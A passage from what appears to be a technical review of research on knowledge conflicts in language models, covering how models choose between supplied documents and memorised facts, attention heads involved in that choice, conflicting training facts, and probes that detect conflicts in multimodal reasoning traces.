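The instructions had the largest effect in most models, but they both named a source and warned that the document might contain errors. In DeepSeek V3, however, giving its own answer first reduced its reliance on the document more than the instruction did, although about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither candidate answer.

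The proposal is useful as a warning against comparing percentages from different set-ups. To work as a theory, it would need the three influences to operate one at a time, so that the quality of the text no longer matters once the instructions resolve the conflict. *Task Matters* gives good reason to doubt that this happens.

### What the task requires

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) kept the facts the same and changed the task. The researchers first identified which answer each of six models consistently preferred, then gave the models passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible contradiction attributes them to the pull of Mars's gravity and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

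| Task | Source the model should use | Effect of a contradicting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence from the passage | The text, without any further knowledge | Little |
| Answer from the passage | The text | Lower accuracy in all six models |
| Answer from memory | What the model learned in training | Lower accuracy in all six models |
| Explain both views | Both | Lower scores in all six models |

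When GPT-5.2 was asked to answer from memory, plausible contradictions in the passage lowered its accuracy far more than implausible ones. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. When asked to answer from the passage instead, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory. Instructions changed how much the model relied on each source, but the unwanted source still influenced its answers.

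The score measures whether the model kept to its earlier view after being told to, so GPT-5.2's fall to 33.7% does not mean that it gave up the truth in most cases. The plausible passages came from the original collections, in which a question can have several acceptable answers, so a passage may have been as correct as the model's view. GPT-4o wrote the implausible passages, so the two sets may differ in more than plausibility.

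GPT-5.5 followed the document in only 6% of Jeripity Venkata's cases under a similar instruction. The two studies used different models and different warnings in their prompts. But one used a single sentence with a randomly chosen name and the other a full passage with a credible answer, which suggests that the quality of the text still affects whether a model follows it when the instructions favour memory.

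Sun and colleagues also added explanations of why the passage differed from the model's view. These explanations helped when the model was supposed to use the passage and hurt when it was supposed to use its memory. Repeating the passage until the text was equally long helped at least as much when the model was supposed to use the passage. The paper is inconsistent about whether repetition harms answers from memory. Its introduction says that it does, but its results section says that the models were not overly distracted.

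Such conflicts can also distort the scoring of experiments. GPT-4o had to judge whether a reply matched the reference answer that people can treat a toothache at home. The reply said this but also repeated the passage's advice to apply motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with a human was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between humans. Many studies of contradictions rely on model judges, whose own knowledge can affect their verdicts in the same way.

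### Attention heads for memory and for text

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for the components that decide between Warsaw and London. A model's last hidden state is the sum of what all its components have added, so one can score each attention head's contribution separately. If h is the head's contribution and u is the list of numbers by which the model scores a given word, then

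score = h · u(London) − h · u(Warsaw).

The score is positive if the head pushes the model toward the answer in the text, and negative if it pushes toward the remembered answer. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to London, the answer in the text, and 2.0 to Warsaw, the remembered answer, which gives a score of −1.5. Multiplying the head's contribution by −0.7 changes these values to −0.35 and −1.4. The score becomes +1.05, so the head now pushes the model toward London.

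In Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 attention heads, one head in layer 15 did the most to favour the memorised answer. Yu and colleagues multiplied its values by −0.7 and ran the model on nearly 63,000 combinations of countries and false capitals. The model gave the text's answer 88% of the time and the memorised one 4%. The negative factor reverses the head's contribution, although the researchers describe it as turning the head down. The result shows that this head can decide the answer, but it doesn't show that weakening the head would be enough.

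Pushing the model towards the memorised answer was harder. The head also promoted geographical words in particular, so it may work only on questions like these, and "memory head" may be too broad a name.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can favor the model's remembered answer with one prompt and the text's answer with another. They removed heads from Gemma-2b, a small Google model, when the prompt contained a single false sentence about a capital and again when it contained a coherent passage making the same claim. The table shows how the probability of the text's answer changed for the four heads whose removal raised it most in the single-sentence case.

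| Head removed | Single false sentence | Coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the conflicting text was a single sentence, removing any of these four heads made the model more likely to follow the text, so all four had been supporting memory. When the text was a persuasive paragraph, two of them supported the text instead. (The paper calls the four "context heads", which is the reverse of Yu and colleagues' usage.) Later work describes this as heads switching roles after a slight change in the conflict, but going from a sentence to a persuasive paragraph is not a small change for a model, even though the disputed fact stays the same.

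Part of the switch could also be a side effect of damaging the model. With the coherent passage, the memorised answer started at a probability of only 0.03, so it had little room to fall. Li and colleagues found that removing nearly any layer's attention or other processing raised this probability, while the same removals lowered it when the prompt contained no conflict. Damage that makes a confident model less certain would produce both results, but it can't explain the whole switch, because two of the four heads kept their direction.

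Changing several attention heads at once doesn't produce the sum of their separate effects. Changing the most useful head raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. A head's contribution depends on what earlier layers pass to it, so changing an early head can alter what a later one does.

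To get around this, Li and colleagues run the model twice. They select only heads whose effect is consistent across the types of conflict, store those heads' outputs in an undisturbed first run, and add scaled copies in the second. This method could almost completely reverse the model's preference for the text, even with coherent passages. The heads evidently influence the choice strongly, but a fixed division into memory heads and text heads is too simple.

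### When two memories disagree

A model can also learn conflicting facts in training, without reading any document that contradicts its memory. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts in four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters by training them further on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the biography came in two versions that differed in one fact, such as the person's university. Another 1,000 people had a single version. For comparison, they trained a copy of each model without the conflicting versions.

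The researchers then converted each layer's hidden state into a provisional prediction for a prompt such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of". In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the predictions of the conflicted model and its twin became more certain at the same pace until layer 40. After that, the twin's prediction settled, while the conflicted model's became less certain. The other three models showed the same pattern near their last layers.

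Patching supports the late location. Copying one layer's attention output from the twin into the conflicted model changed the answer most often in the last few layers, with the best layer succeeding between 21% and 67% of the time. But both methods are somewhat biased towards late layers. A provisional prediction can reveal a competing fact only once that fact is in a form that affects the next word, and a patch just before the output has few layers after it that could undo its effect. The competing facts may interact earlier in a form that these methods miss.

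Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that resolve conflicts in general. They patched only the heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases. On the invented people, this changed the answer in 5% of cases for GPT2-XL and 52% for Qwen3-4B. With real people and events, the rates were 3% to 29%. Patching worked much better when they chose heads separately for each case, reaching 92% for Qwen3-4B on the invented people.

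They conclude that models probably have no universal set of conflict-resolving heads and that separate circuits retrieve each fact, with the stronger signal determining the answer. The low rates for real subjects fit this, although the 52% rate in one model is hard to dismiss. They acknowledge that their search was coarse and could have missed a shared circuit.

Even the conflicts about real subjects were partly artificial, because the researchers created them by training the models on altered versions of real facts. The models may already have learned the original facts from many sources. Nobody has yet shown that conflicts arising naturally in training develop the same way.

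### Present in the input, active at a step

In all of these experiments, the model gives a single short answer. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, followed conflicts through more than 7,500 reasoning traces from three models that take images as well as text. The conflicts were between the image and the text, or between one of these and the model's memory.

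They distinguish a conflict that is present in the input from one that is active at a particular step. Suppose a photograph shows a green fire engine. A conflict is present as soon as a model that expects fire engines to be red receives the photograph. It is active only at steps that rely on incompatible facts, for instance if the trace describes the engine as green and later reasons from its being red. A present conflict need not be active at any given step:

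P(active at step t | present in the input) < 1.

The table shows the share of traces in which the conflict became active at least once.

| Model | Image and memory | Image and text | Text and memory | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2V-11B-cot | 64% | 82% | 86% | 78% |
| R1-Onevision-7B | 60% | 86% | 88% | 79% |
| Ocean-R1-7B | 89% | 90% | 89% | 90% |

Tang and colleagues point out that the overall rates of 78% to 90% come from inputs designed to provoke conflicts, so they reveal little about ordinary use. They also define an active conflict as a state inside the model but identify it from the written trace, which another language model annotated. The rates therefore measure how often a conflict appears in the trace, and a conflict that the model detected and resolved without mentioning it would count as inactive.

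Active conflicts cover about 4% to 7% of the tokens in a trace on average, usually in several separate stretches. The researchers trained probes to detect whether a conflict was active at each token and, if so, which type. One probe, for which detailed results are given, correctly identified 88.7% of the conflict-free tokens but missed 46.6% of the tokens in conflict. For conflicts between image and memory, it missed 67.1%.

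If 5% of tokens were in conflict, only about one alarm in five would be correct, so the alarms would be a weak basis for monitoring a trace as the model writes it.

The paper's headline AUROCs, from 0.93 to 0.99, are for whole stretches of text, each given the score of its highest-scoring token. This is reasonable for classifying stretches that someone has already marked, but a monitor would not know in advance where a stretch begins and ends. On single tokens, the same simple probes had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.97.

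The probes were very good at telling the types of conflict apart, but this may be easier than it sounds, because each input contained only one type and the conflicts between text and memory did not involve an image. A probe could identify a conflict between text and memory from the kind of task, without detecting the conflict itself. The signals were strongest in the middle to late layers, around layer 20 in the two 7-billion-parameter models, somewhat earlier than the last few layers, where Pham and colleagues located conflicts within memory.

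### Strengthening and reversing a preference

Tang and colleagues then tried to control which source the models followed. One method used the probe to adjust the probability of each candidate token, multiplying it by e^(αP), where P is the probe's estimate that no conflict will be active after that token and α sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the probe gives them P = 0.2 and P = 0.9. With α = 2, the products are 0.6 × e^0.4 = 0.90 and 0.4 × e^1.8 = 2.42. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.27 and 0.73, so the second candidate is now more likely.

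Pushing the models towards one source generally worked, but pushing them towards the other usually failed or made their answers worse. Using the probe to guide them in the easier direction reduced obvious errors by about 30%. In R1-Onevision, the measured rate of active conflict between image and text fell from 0.10 to 0.02. Other methods were less dependable. For example, steering the hidden states raised the same model's rate of active conflict between text and memory from 0.15 to 0.20.

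The researchers conclude that a model's existing preference is easier to strengthen than to reverse. But they defined the easier direction as towards the source that the benchmark treats as true, rather than by measuring what each model preferred beforehand. That source was the image when there was one and otherwise the model's memory. The results also fit the simpler explanation that helping a model be right is easier than making it consistently wrong.

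They suggest that training models to follow instructions has biased them towards what the user provides. This doesn't fit the results for conflicts between text and memory, where it was easier to move the model away from the user's text. Yu and colleagues found the opposite in Pythia, which was easier to move towards the text. Neither source seems to be easier to promote in general.

### From remembered facts to reasoning steps

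The distinction between present and active conflicts also applies well to a model's own steps. When the egg trace contains 3 + 4 = 6, a conflict with the correct sum is present from that line on for any model that can add. It becomes active only if a later step uses 7 or repeats the addition. A trace that uses the 6 to get 20 dollars may never do either. If so, the model never compared the two sums, and a better method of choosing between them would not have helped.

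The findings about evidence quality suggest why such errors go uncorrected. When a name is swapped into an otherwise unchanged passage, the rest of the passage still contains clues to the original. Similarly, when a planted 3 + 4 = 6 is followed by "she uses 7 eggs", the 7 is a clue to the correct sum. A trace that uses 6 from then on lacks that mismatch and is more like a passage written from scratch to support a false answer. The small models tested by Bertolazzi and colleagues fit this pattern, since they mostly missed a wrong sum when the conclusion matched it. The parallel is only suggestive, because those models were comparing numbers, not judging how convincing a text was.

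How well a model knows the competing claim probably matters in both settings. Models resist documents more on famous subjects and recover from planted errors more often on easy problems, where they can readily produce an alternative to what the text says.

A model can recall that Warsaw is the capital of Poland while reading the question, but the result of a long calculation doesn't exist until the model works it out. Yu and colleagues and Li and colleagues identified attention heads that influence the recall of facts, but neither group tested them on arithmetic. Fouilhé and colleagues allowed at most ten tokens for a written answer, so their results are weak evidence of what a reasoning model would do with time to check.

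The right way to resolve the conflict also differs. Following a document is often correct because it may be newer than the model's training, and an instruction can make either the document or the model's memory the right source to use. But a false step such as 3 + 4 = 6 is a bad basis for calculating Janet's earnings, whatever the instructions are. A model that often follows documents therefore won't necessarily follow its own false steps. Tsui also found that the same error has different effects in the user's turn and in the model's.

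The multimodal study covers conflicts among images, supplied text and memory, but not conflicts between two steps of a reasoning trace, so its 78–90% figure can't serve as an estimate for the latter. Researchers could get an estimate by planting a false sum in traces and marking whether each later step uses the false result, uses the right one or repeats the calculation.
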